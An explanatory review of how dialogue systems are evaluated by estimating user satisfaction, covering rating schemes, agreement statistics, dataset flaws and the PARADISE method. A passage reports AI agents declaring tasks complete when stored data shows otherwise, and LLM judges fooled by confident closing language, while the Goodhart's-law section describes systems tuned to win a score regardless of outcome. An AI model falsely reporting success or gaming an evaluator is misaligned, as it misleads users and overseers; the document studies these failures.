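# User satisfaction estimation for evaluating dialogue systems: assumptions, methods and limits

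## What user satisfaction estimation measures and what it assumes

User satisfaction estimation is the practice of predicting, from the record of a person's conversation with a dialogue system, how satisfied that person was. A dialogue system is software that converses with people in ordinary language, by speech or in writing, such as a phone line that gives bus times, a shop's customer-service chat, or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Developers use the prediction instead of asking the user, and treat it as a measure of how good the system is.

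*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) separates task-oriented systems, which help a user complete a defined task, from conversational agents, which talk on open topics. An evaluator can specify the goal of a task-oriented dialogue in advance, and the ideal dialogue reaches it in as few exchanges as possible. Open-ended systems have no such goal, and their builders usually want people to keep talking, so twenty exchanges can be a bad sign for a ticket line but a good one for a chat companion. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) likewise notes that open-ended systems lack a final measure of success. General assistants now do both kinds of work, often within one conversation.

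### Why evaluators want an automatic measure

The obvious way to find out whether users are satisfied is to ask them, but few answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers pressed a button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share of users who leave such feedback at 1–3%, and cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction. Recruited testers do answer, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, call human evaluation intrusive, slow and impossible to scale. It must also be repeated for every new version of the system.

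Some researchers tried to evaluate dialogue systems without users by borrowing metrics from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences in the system's reply also occur in a reference reply written by a person. This works tolerably for translation, where good answers resemble each other, but good replies in a conversation need not. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie and the reference reply declines. A system's reply that accepts and mentions a film about Turing is also reasonable, but it scores 0.

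They also measured the correlation between BLEU and human judgements of replies. Correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in step and 0 when they are unrelated. The most common version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with human judgements on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical support chats, while the correlation between two groups of human judges was about 0.95. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) compared whole open-domain systems and found a correlation of −0.883, meaning that people tended to like systems with more word overlap less.

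### From a conversation to a rating

In an invented hotel booking dialogue, a user asks for a room on Friday night and the system offers one on Saturday. The user replies that they said Friday, and the system confirms that the room is booked. If a turn means one user message together with the system's reply, this dialogue has two turns: the request with the wrong offer, then the correction with the confirmation.

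A satisfaction estimator takes a conversation, or the system's logs of it, and predicts a rating. Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, write a dialogue of T turns as D = {(U₁, R₁), …, (U_T, R_T)}, where U is a user message and R is the system's reply. The task is to learn P(s_T | D), the probability of each satisfaction level s at turn T given the dialogue up to that point. Some versions use more inputs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, add the user's profile and past ratings, because a concise answer can please one person and disappoint another.

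The usual scale has five points. In the guidelines that Sun and colleagues gave their annotators, 2 means that the system understood the request but did nothing to satisfy it, and 4 means that it satisfied the request but took extra turns or gave surplus information. Under these guidelines, the first hotel turn earns a 2, or a 1 if the system never understood the date, and the second earns a 4, provided the booking is for Friday. These are turn-level ratings. Dialogue-level satisfaction is one rating for the whole conversation, and it need not be the average of the turn ratings, since a guest in a hurry might remember only the mistake.

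The estimator's input depends on when it runs. Before-utterance prediction uses the dialogue up to the system's latest reply, which for the first hotel turn means the Friday request and the Saturday offer. After-utterance prediction also uses the user's next message, here the correction, which reveals the user's dissatisfaction. Abolghasemi and colleagues note that predicting earlier is harder but more useful to a live system, which can still adjust before the user gets annoyed.

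People often confuse satisfaction estimators with task success, user simulators and LLM judges. Task success is whether the user got what they wanted, checked independently of anyone's opinion. For the hotel, someone looks in the reservations database for a Friday booking. A user simulator is a program that plays the guest so that developers can test the system without people. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a conversation. It can serve as a satisfaction estimator, depending on what its prompt asks for and what evidence it receives. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) built one judge that estimates satisfaction and one that does not. The first is prompted to act as a shopper who sees only the conversation and rates how it felt. The second is prompted to act as an operations supervisor who sees the customer's goal and the system's actions, and scores service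 and policy.

Agents sometimes say a task is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of the failures were cases in which the agent declared the task done but the stored data showed otherwise. A satisfaction estimator may have only the agent's statement, such as "The room is booked", as evidence.

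### The statistics

Researchers judge estimators, and the human ratings behind them, with a few statistics, including two forms of correlation. Linear (Pearson) correlation, r, measures how closely the points fit a straight line, while rank (Spearman) correlation, ρ, measures only how well the order matches. Suppose four users give ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an estimator with a ten-point scale outputs 1, 2, 3 and 10. The order matches perfectly, so ρ is 1, but r is 0.89. If the estimator swaps the top two conversations, ρ drops to 0.8. Neither form detects a constant error, so an estimator that rates every user one point too high still correlates perfectly.

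Agreement between raters needs a correction for luck. If two people each mark 90 of 100 conversations as satisfactory, and do so at random, they will still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

So 82% agreement here gives κ = 0, and 92% gives (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56. The correction for chance is smaller when the labels are more balanced. In a worked example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, and this 85% agreement gives κ = 0.69. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports 59% agreement (κ = 0.337) between people and LLM judges on which of two systems a user would prefer, ties included. When ratings have an order, a weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than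 one between 4 and 5. Kappa is unreliable when nearly every label is the same, so Abolghasemi and colleagues used plain percentages for one of their checks.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from random rating. For example, if observed disagreement is 0.1 and expected disagreement is 0.5, alpha is 0.8. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, repeat the usual interpretation that an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable and one below 0.67 is poor.

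Chance is also a problem when evaluating the estimator itself, because satisfied users usually far outnumber dissatisfied ones (label skew). For example, suppose that users were dissatisfied in 10 of 100 conversations. Estimator A always outputs "satisfied". Estimator B flags eight conversations as dissatisfied and is right about four.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
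| Recall, dissatisfied | 0 | 0.40 |
| Recall, satisfied | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Average of the two recalls | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| F1 for dissatisfied | 0 | 0.44 |

Recall is the share of a class that the estimator finds. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean recall across classes, with every class weighted equally. Blind guessing gives a UAR of 0.5 with two classes and 0.2 with five. Precision is the share of the estimator's flags that are right, which is 4 of 8 for B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for B is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. A and B have the same accuracy.

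F1 depends on the dissatisfaction score above which an estimator flags a conversation. Area under a curve summarizes performance across all such thresholds. The common version, AUC, plots the share of dissatisfied conversations caught against the share of satisfied ones wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a random dissatisfied conversation gets a higher dissatisfaction score than a random satisfied one. If two dissatisfied conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three satisfied ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A second version plots precision against recall. Its chance level is the share of dissatisfied conversations in the data, so an area of 0.3 is poor if that share is 0.3 but respectable if it is 0.05.

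### The five assumptions

All these statistics compare one set of ratings or labels with another. Inferring from them that one system is better than another requires five assumptions, and the inference fails if any of them is false.

1. A satisfied user is evidence of a good system. Deriu and colleagues put it as the idea that users' satisfaction approximates a system's usability. That is reasonable when people can tell whether they got what they came for, and the hotel guest cannot until Friday. Nam and colleagues concede that a developer may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one they do not understand. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave failed tasks 3.55 out of 5 on delivery and 2.39 after checking the result, though part of that fall penalises agents that had rightly stopped at a draft.

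2. The ratings record what the user felt. Some ratings are self-reports, from the person who had the conversation, and others are third-party ratings, from someone who only read or heard it. Both can miss. Deriu and colleagues collect the complaints about self-reports: people read the same question differently, forget the details of the task the laboratory set them, and probably volunteer a rating more often when things went well. As for third parties, they cite a comparison in which experts' ratings correlated with users' own at ρ = 0.66. That is close enough to be useful, but it leaves plenty of conversations on which the expert and the user part ways.

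3. That feeling can be read from the conversation. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, point out that most work takes this for granted, and they tested it on 107 English ChatGPT dialogues whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Models had to detect the dissatisfaction, mostly from what the user typed next. The best reached an area under the precision–recall curve of about 33%, where chance is 17.8%. There is a trace, then, and it is faint. The hotel guest who types a correction leaves evidence; one who sighs and books elsewhere leaves none.

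4. An estimator fitted on some systems and users holds for others. The early framework PARADISE, which fits a formula to dialogue logs, explained 47% of the variation in ratings by novice users, and the same formula explained only 4% for experienced users. People also differ within one group. Wang and colleagues had LLM judges predict the turn ratings of 90 Chinese users, and judges without any information about the individual managed rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16. Adding a summary of each user's past ratings and preferences raised this to 0.37.

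5. The score keeps its meaning once developers choose or train systems by it. Bodhwani and colleagues warn that teams tune their systems against such scores, and that a stand-in for a goal tends to drift away from the goal once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). Suppose the hotel estimator favours dialogues that end on a cheerful confirmation. Among twenty candidate systems, the winner may be the one that confirms most cheerfully, whether or not there is a room. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a weakness of this kind in LLM judges, which took confident closing language in customer-service dialogues as evidence that the task was complete. Validating the estimator beforehand offers limited protection, because tuning changes the dialogues it has to rate.

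## Collecting the ratings an estimator learns from

An estimator learns from rated conversations, so its builders must first collect ratings. They have to decide who gives the ratings, whether each one applies to a turn or to the whole dialogue, whether the rater sees the user's next message, and what the numbers on the scale mean. These choices determine how closely the ratings reflect what the user felt.

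### Who rates, what, when and on what scale

Users are the obvious people to rate their own satisfaction, but their ratings are hard to collect. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, consider collecting them during telephone calls. Callers would have to press a key or say a number after every exchange, which would lengthen the call, cost them money and disturb the dialogue they are rating. Most of them only want a bus time. Researchers can give laboratory volunteers an easier way to rate, but the volunteers do invented tasks and lose nothing if the system fails. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, describe a dilemma between using real users who do fake tasks and using real calls rated by an expert who pretends to be the caller.

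The raters in both papers are "experts" only in a loose sense, since they are advanced students of computer science and engineering. Other teams hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. This is easier to scale up and brings in more points of view, but the workers may know little about dialogue systems. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) hired 70 crowdworkers for *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, and 78% of them had no experience with dialogue systems.

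A dialogue-level rating takes one question, or a short survey after the call as in PARADISE. Turn-level ratings show where a dialogue went wrong, but someone has to judge every turn. In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) tried to avoid that work by learning turn ratings from dialogue ratings alone. Their predictions beat random guessing, but Schmitt and colleagues, who reviewed this and a similar attempt, judged the results close to random.

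Turn ratings do not simply add up to a dialogue rating either. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers rate 40 conversations in which one party recommends films to the other. The dialogue as a whole was rated satisfactory 96% of the time when a turn was relevant, and still 43% of the time when it was not. A film that the user accepted in the last turn affected the dialogue rating more than anything earlier.

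Studies differ in whether raters see the user's next message. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), four of the paper's own authors scored 30 system replies from each of four datasets, with and without the user's next message, and agreed much more when they could see it. Siro and colleagues also showed raters the next message in their 2023 study, reasoning that a user's wishes change from turn to turn. They told workers to judge by the user's reaction alone, so if the user replies "I don't like that movie", the recommendation should be rated irrelevant, whatever the worker thinks of the film.

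Sun and colleagues had annotators rate each point in the dialogue without seeing the user's next utterance. Higashinaka and colleagues also forbade their annotator to look ahead, to make her situation more like the user's. Such labels suit estimators that predict satisfaction before the user's next utterance. An estimator trained on labels made after annotators have read that utterance may learn to detect typed complaints and little else.

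Five-point scales are the most common. Sun and colleagues prefer them to a yes-or-no label because a scale can record how far a reply succeeded. Higashinaka and colleagues used seven-point scales to rate how smooth the conversation was, how close the user felt to the system, and how willing the user was to continue. The number of points probably matters less than what raters are told the points mean and whether each score has to build on the previous one.

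### Interaction Quality

Schmitt and colleagues designed the Interaction Quality scheme for spoken dialogue systems, using recorded calls to Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University line that gives bus times in Pittsburgh. They avoided the term "user satisfaction" because only users can say how satisfied they are. Their raters take the caller's point of view but judge how the interaction is going. Three raters scored the 4,885 exchanges in 200 calls. An exchange pairs the system's prompt with the caller's answer, so the rater normally hears the caller's reaction before giving a score.

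The rater keeps a running score for each call, which starts at 5 because nothing has gone wrong yet and normally changes by at most one point per exchange. Hot anger can lower it by two points, and if the dialogue collapses, for instance because a frustrated caller hangs up, the rater can drop it straight to 1. After a long bad stretch, the score should recover slowly. Anger that the dialogue did not cause need not lower the score, and if the system correctly tells the caller that a request is out of scope, the task counts as completed. The rater judges each new query afresh, but its first score carries over from the previous one.

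In one low-scoring call, the caller wants the 28X bus to the airport. The system recognizes this as 56C, then keeps proposing an 11 p.m. departure that the caller never mentioned. After about thirty prompts, it says that "AIRPORT and AIRPORT are both the same stop" and asks for a different stop.

The three raters' scores correlated at ρ = 0.72, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. The raters mostly agreed on when a call was getting worse but often disagreed on the exact score. All three gave different scores in 21% of exchanges, leaving no majority, so Schmitt and colleagues took the median. Some of the correlation probably comes from the rating rules, which require raters to start high and move in small steps.

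Ultes and colleagues then compared expert ratings with user ratings. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to the same bus system and rated 2,897 exchanges during the calls, and experts rated the same calls. The two sets of ratings correlated at ρ = 0.66, the figure that Deriu and colleagues cite, with a weighted kappa of 0.5, but they still differed significantly. Some of the agreement was built in because every call started at a rating of 5 for both groups.

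Ultes and colleagues also trained models on the experts' ratings and tested them on the users' ratings. The method that did best when trained on users' ratings had an unweighted average recall of 0.50, which fell to 0.34 when it was trained on experts' ratings, where chance is 0.20. They still recommend expert ratings because these are cheaper and similar enough to users' ratings for most uses. That argument is fair if the purpose is to let a system change its behaviour during a call, but weaker if it is to report how satisfied the users were.

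*A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus* (2012) released LEGO, a larger set of rated calls with 347 dialogues and 9,083 exchanges.

### Response Quality

In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) at Amazon propose a rating scheme called Response Quality for the company's voice assistant, Alexa. They argue that keeping a running tally burdens the rater's memory and makes it hard to tell which turn caused a problem. Raters instead listen to the audio and score only the system's response to the current request, from 1 if the system fails to understand the user's goal to 5 if it satisfies the goal completely. They have access to the whole conversation, so they can consider what the user did next, such as rephrasing the request.

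To test the scheme, eight people pursued 30 set goals with Alexa. For half of the goals they rated each response on its own (Response Quality), and for the other half they gave a running rating of the interaction so far (Interaction Quality). Annotators then rated 950 turns for Response Quality and 700 for Interaction Quality. The three Response Quality annotators ranked the turns in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.94), and their average rating correlated with the users' own at 0.76. For Interaction Quality, the correlation was 0.26 between annotators and 0.36 between their average rating and the users' own.

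That is much lower than the 0.72 among raters on the bus line. A follow-up, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), reports similar figures (0.20 and 0.32) and gives a likely reason. Annotators had to mark where the user began a new interaction, and they agreed on this barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.16. Someone who calls a bus line usually wants one thing, while an Alexa user may jump from music to a calendar to the weather. If a new query calls for a fresh judgement, two raters who disagree about where it starts can disagree about everything after it. Users were also sometimes unsure of their own running rating, and the researchers dropped those turns.

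The test of Response Quality was easy, however. Only eight users took part, the researchers set their goals, and most of those goals came from domains where a single command is enough. Of the 30,500 turns that Bodigutla and colleagues went on to label, 90% came from such domains. Success is easy to judge there: when someone asks for the latest hits, either music starts or it doesn't. Even in this test, a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in users' ratings unexplained. That share would probably be larger for long conversations, such as those about a disputed refund.

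### The USS dataset

Researchers training an estimator on text often start with User Satisfaction Simulation (USS), which Sun and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 6,800 dialogues from five existing corpora. A pool of 40 hired annotators rated every turn and each dialogue as a whole, on a scale that resembles Amazon's except at the top.

| Rating | Response Quality | USS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails to understand the goal | Fails to understand and fulfil the request |
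| 2 | Understands the goal but does not satisfy it in any way | Understands the request but does not satisfy it in any way |
| 3 | Partially satisfies the goal | Understands the request, and partially satisfies it or explains how the user can get it fulfilled |
| 4 | Mostly satisfies the goal | Satisfies the request, but with surplus information or extra turns |
| 5 | Completely satisfies the goal | Satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

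In the hotel dialogue, the confirmed Friday booking gets a 4 in USS. It would get a 5 for Response Quality, which does not penalise the extra turn. Under Interaction Quality, the score would start at 5, drop to 4 at the Saturday offer, and perhaps return to 5.

Sun and colleagues kept only dialogues in which an emotion classifier, trained on Reddit posts for English and Weibo posts for Chinese, detected anger, disgust, fear or sadness. They presumably wanted to include more dissatisfied users, but as a result USS can't be used to estimate how common dissatisfaction normally is. The filter may also have selected dialogues for emotions unrelated to the system. Two of the corpora are about films, where a request for something scary could be classified as fear. The filter can hardly have removed anything from one of these, CCPE, which has only 502 dialogues. The paper's table lists 500 of them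 in USS. The text gives 300, but only 500 is consistent with the total of 6,800.

At least three annotators rated each dialogue, and a fourth checked any case in which all three ratings differed. The reported agreement is a Fleiss' kappa of 0.574 (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). Sun and colleagues describe removing the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others before they report this figure, so it probably overstates how much annotators agree on this task.

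The ratings are very uneven. In MultiWOZ, a corpus of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and the like, annotators gave a 3 to 11,141 of 12,553 turns. They gave a 1 to twelve turns and a 5 to six. Two raters who handed out ratings at random in these proportions would agree on about 79% of turns. The other corpora are only a little more balanced:

| Corpus | Dialogues | Who answered the user | Rated 1–2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4–5 |
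|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDDC (Chinese online shopping) | 3,300 | Unclear | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| SGD (16 kinds of task) | 1,000 | Probably a person | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| MultiWOZ (travel and local services) | 1,000 | A person | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 1,000 | A person | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| CCPE (film preferences) | 500 | Unclear | 22% | 77% | 1% |

Part of this skew probably comes from the scale. When the hotel system asks "For how many nights?", it has understood the request and moved it forward without fulfilling it, which is close to the definition of a 3. Most turns in a booking dialogue are steps like that. A 3 in USS may therefore mean that the task is under way, and is weak evidence that the user is lukewarm.

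The third column shows a bigger problem for anyone who wants to evaluate software, which is that none of the five corpora clearly has software in the system's role. MultiWOZ is a Wizard-of-Oz corpus, in which a person plays the system. Sun and colleagues seem to count SGD as one too, though they also describe it as conversations between a human and a virtual assistant. In ReDial, people recommended films to each other. For JDDC, they say only that the conversations are real and that some customers switch to "manual customer service", so it is unclear whether software, staff or both had been answering. The "assistant" in CCPE could be a person or software.

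In at least 2,000 of the 6,800 dialogues in USS, and probably 3,000, annotators who were told to rate a system were rating a person. People seldom get stuck in a loop or repeatedly mishear a bus number, which may be one reason the lowest rating is so rare. These dialogues contain few of the failures that software makes, which weakens the assumption that an estimator trained on them will work for other systems. The "users" in MultiWOZ and ReDial were also acting, so the ratings could not have matched any real user's satisfaction. Many of the neural models described later were nevertheless trained on USS.

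### Outsiders' ratings against users' own

Evidence from dialogues about bus times and Alexa commands suggests that outside raters can infer much of the satisfaction that users report. Raters can usually tell there whether the system did what the user asked. When the dialogue has no such task, their ratings match users' reports much less closely.

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compares an expert's overall ratings with those of real users who had chatted with bots in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for systems that talk on open topics. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.13. The expert was harsher, rating 56% of the conversations 1 or 2, against 40% for the users.

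In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) studied casual Japanese conversations between volunteers and an animated character controlled by a hidden operator. Immediately after their conversation, 60 participants watched a video of it and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Five outsiders watched the same videos and also rated the participants' enjoyment of each exchange. The correlation between a participant's ratings and the mean of the outsiders' ratings averaged 0.43, but it ranged from almost none (0.01) for one participant to 0.79 for another.

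For a larger group of 155 conversations, participants and outsiders also rated the dialogue on 18 items, such as how boring, friendly or unsatisfying it was. Their answers correlated most on "unsatisfying", at 0.38. One underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers but only 48% in the participants'. Komatani and colleagues take this to mean that outsiders form a fairly simple impression, good or bad, while participants have more complicated feelings.

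The most recent of these comparisons is about customer service, perhaps the setting where companies are most likely to use an estimator. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people wrote to what they thought was a chatbot about invented problems with flights, orders or phone contracts. A person wrote the replies, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative end. After their first conversation, participants labelled the emotions they had felt in it, and three outsiders labelled emotions from the text. The outsiders agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance, and with the participant at an average of 0.21.

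These are emotion labels, not satisfaction ratings, and the participants were mostly students with a made-up complaint, so the number does not transfer directly. The pattern is still worrying. Outsiders agreed almost perfectly about gratitude (0.96), presumably because customers write "thank you", but in 56% of the cases where anyone marked gratitude, only the outsider marked it. By contrast, more than 70% of relief labels came from the participants alone. Outsiders also sometimes labeled a message neutral when the participant said they had been annoyed. An estimator trained on the outsiders' labels would mistake politeness for warmth, even though those labels are consistent.

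High agreement among raters therefore shows that they interpreted the conversation in the same way, but it does not show whether they interpreted it as the user did. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye* (2024) points out that earlier automatic evaluators were built to match outsiders' judgements and were not checked against those of the person in the conversation.

### Differences between raters

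Outsiders do not always agree with one another either. *Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues* (Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues, 2010) examined individual differences in turn-by-turn ratings. According to Schmitt and colleagues, two experts scored each turn from 1 to 7 for that study, and the correlation between raters in this line of work was between 0.04 and 0.32. These figures led Schmitt and colleagues to write guidelines for Interaction Quality. In the other 2010 paper, Higashinaka and colleagues dealt with the problem by using one annotator's ratings "for the sake of consistency", but the resulting model predicts how one person would have felt.

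In a 2022 study of why raters differ, Siro and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate each of the 40 film conversations. Fleiss' kappa for overall impression was 0.412. The researchers classed 26 dialogues as satisfactory and 6 as unsatisfactory, and called the other 8 subjective because the workers were too divided. The workers' written comments suggest that they were rating different things. Some only needed the recommendation to be relevant, while others wanted an interesting conversation. Some disliked it when the recommender gave an opinion about a film. Others blamed the user for answering badly, and this affected their impression of the dialogue although it should not lower a rating of the user's satisfaction.

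The overall rating correlated most strongly with whether the recommender got the user interested in an unfamiliar film and whether the user accepted a suggestion (ρ = 0.79 for both). The same workers gave the overall and aspect ratings one after the other, which tends to raise such correlations. In the 2023 study, which had 200 dialogues, the correlations were lower, at 0.62 and 0.60. The claim that satisfaction means different things to different raters looks well supported, but how much each aspect contributes is less certain.

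Most datasets merge the ratings into one label, which hides these differences. Schmitt and colleagues take the median, and Bodigutla and colleagues take the mean. In their larger study, Siro and colleagues discarded ratings far from the mean and settled the remaining ties themselves. With a median or mean, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 produce the same label as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, although every rater found the first dialogue mediocre, while one found the second terrible and another found it excellent. A team that keeps the individual ratings can still distinguish the two dialogues.

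The same applies to self-reports. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues) notes that developers usually average ratings over all users, which hides differences such as personality. *Data-driven Approach to Uncover User Satisfaction Structure in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) builds such differences into its model. It assumes that each user starts with a budget of patience, larger for harder tasks, that every turn uses some of it up, and that two users can score the same reply differently. These assumptions are plausible, but the paper does not measure whether they hold.

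### Why teams still use third-party ratings

Most training data comes from people who were not in the conversation, partly because they rate more consistently than users do. Users' ratings also reflect things that a developer may not want to measure, such as a dislike of talking to machines, an irritating synthetic voice or noise on the line. Schmitt and colleagues expect experts to learn to ignore these over a series of calls. Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose of the ratings, since a caller who hates the voice is less satisfied.

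The stronger argument for using outside raters is coverage. They can rate every turn of any recorded conversation, including those of the great majority of users, who never press a feedback button. Amazon had 30,500 turns from 26 domains labeled, with three annotators for each turn, without interrupting any customers. Outside raters can also work later and at any speed, which keeps the cost down.

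Third-party ratings are also easier for a model to learn. Using the same bus calls, the same 43 measurements from the system's logs and the same method, Ultes and colleagues predicted experts' ratings with a kappa of 0.68 and users' ratings with a kappa of 0.51. Komatani and colleagues report the same tendency for enjoyment. They explain that outsiders and the model can use only what is visible and audible in the dialogue, while users' ratings also depend on things they keep to themselves.

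This makes third-party ratings convenient for training but risky as the only test. An estimator can predict them well because it misses what the raters miss, and it will then score higher than it would against the users' own ratings. A team that uses outside raters can guard against this by also collecting users' ratings for a sample of the same conversations and reporting the estimator's results on both.

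## Predicting satisfaction from counts and logs of the dialogue

Early estimators predicted satisfaction from things that a system logs or a person can count, such as the length of the call, the number of speech recognition failures, and whether the user found the right train. They made little use of the words in the conversation. PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), which researchers at AT&T published in 1997, established this approach. Later estimators use more measurements and more flexible models, but many still rely on logs.

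### How PARADISE works

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) starts from a comparison of two Italian train-timetable systems. A user asks to travel from Torino to Milano, and both systems mishear the first city. Agent A checks it explicitly, asking, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" Agent B checks it within its next question, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" In the original study, Agent A completed more tasks, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the study had no way to decide whether task completion or dialogue length mattered more. Walker and colleagues propose to settle such questions by asking users how satisfied they were and calculating how much each factor contributes to their satisfaction.

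The evaluator first describes the task in a table of attributes and possible values, called an attribute-value matrix. The timetable task has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, time of day and departure time. Each scenario given to test users has a key with the right values, such as Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m. The table specifies what information the user and the system must exchange, but not how, so the same key works for both agents.

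Task success is measured with Cohen's kappa (κ), the agreement between the key and the values the dialogue arrived at, corrected for chance. In an invented test with 100 dialogues per agent, 79.5% of agent A's values match the key and 59% of agent B's. Chance agreement, which Walker and colleagues calculate from how often each value occurs in the keys, is 7.9%. That gives κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. The correction is meant to make tasks of different difficulty comparable, since a system that chooses between two values is right by luck more often than one that chooses among fifty. The correction also depends on how the evaluator groups the values. For departure city alone, chance agreement is 26.5%, so A's κ is only 0.70 even though 78% of its cities are correct.

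Dialogue costs are anything the evaluator wants less of. Some measure efficiency, such as elapsed time or the number of utterances. Others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances, which the user or system uses to correct a misunderstanding. The full Torino dialogue with agent A has 23 utterances, 10 of them repairs. The one with agent B has 10 utterances and half a repair, because the user's only correction also supplies the time of day, so only half of it counts as repair.

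Seconds, utterances and kappa have different scales, so the evaluator normalises each measure x:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean. After this step, a value of 1 always means one standard deviation above average. The formula is then

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are weights. The weights come from multiple linear regression, which finds the values that bring the formula as close as possible to the ratings that test users gave in a survey. Once evaluators have the weights, they can stop running surveys and predict satisfaction from the counts alone.

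### The sixteen-user example

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with sixteen invented users, eight for each agent, who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| User | Agent | Repairs | Utterances | κ | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 30 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 30 | 52 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 20 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | A | 10 | 23 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 36 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
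| 7 | A | 30 | 75 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 8 | A | 30 | 60 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 11 | B | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | B | 18 | 45 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 14 | B | 22 | 50 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 15 | B | 18 | 34 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 16 | B | 18 | 40 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Mean | A | 27 | 49.5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Mean | B | 10.1 | 27.8 | 0.66 | 3.5 |

A first regression on all three measures finds that only kappa and repairs are significant predictors. The number of utterances has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs and so adds little. A second regression without it gives

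Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

This formula explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction, where 100% would be perfect prediction and 0% no better than always guessing the average.

User 5 had a kappa of 1 and 10 repairs. Across all sixteen users, the mean kappa is 0.747 (standard deviation 0.348) and the mean number of repairs is 18.5 (standard deviation 12.3). The normalised values are therefore 0.73 and −0.69, and the score is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. User 5's predicted satisfaction is thus 0.83 standard deviations above average, or 4.3 on the six-point scale. The actual rating is 4. The score can be converted to a rating in this way because the published weights follow from the table only if one normalises the satisfaction ratings too, a step Walker and colleagues do not mention.

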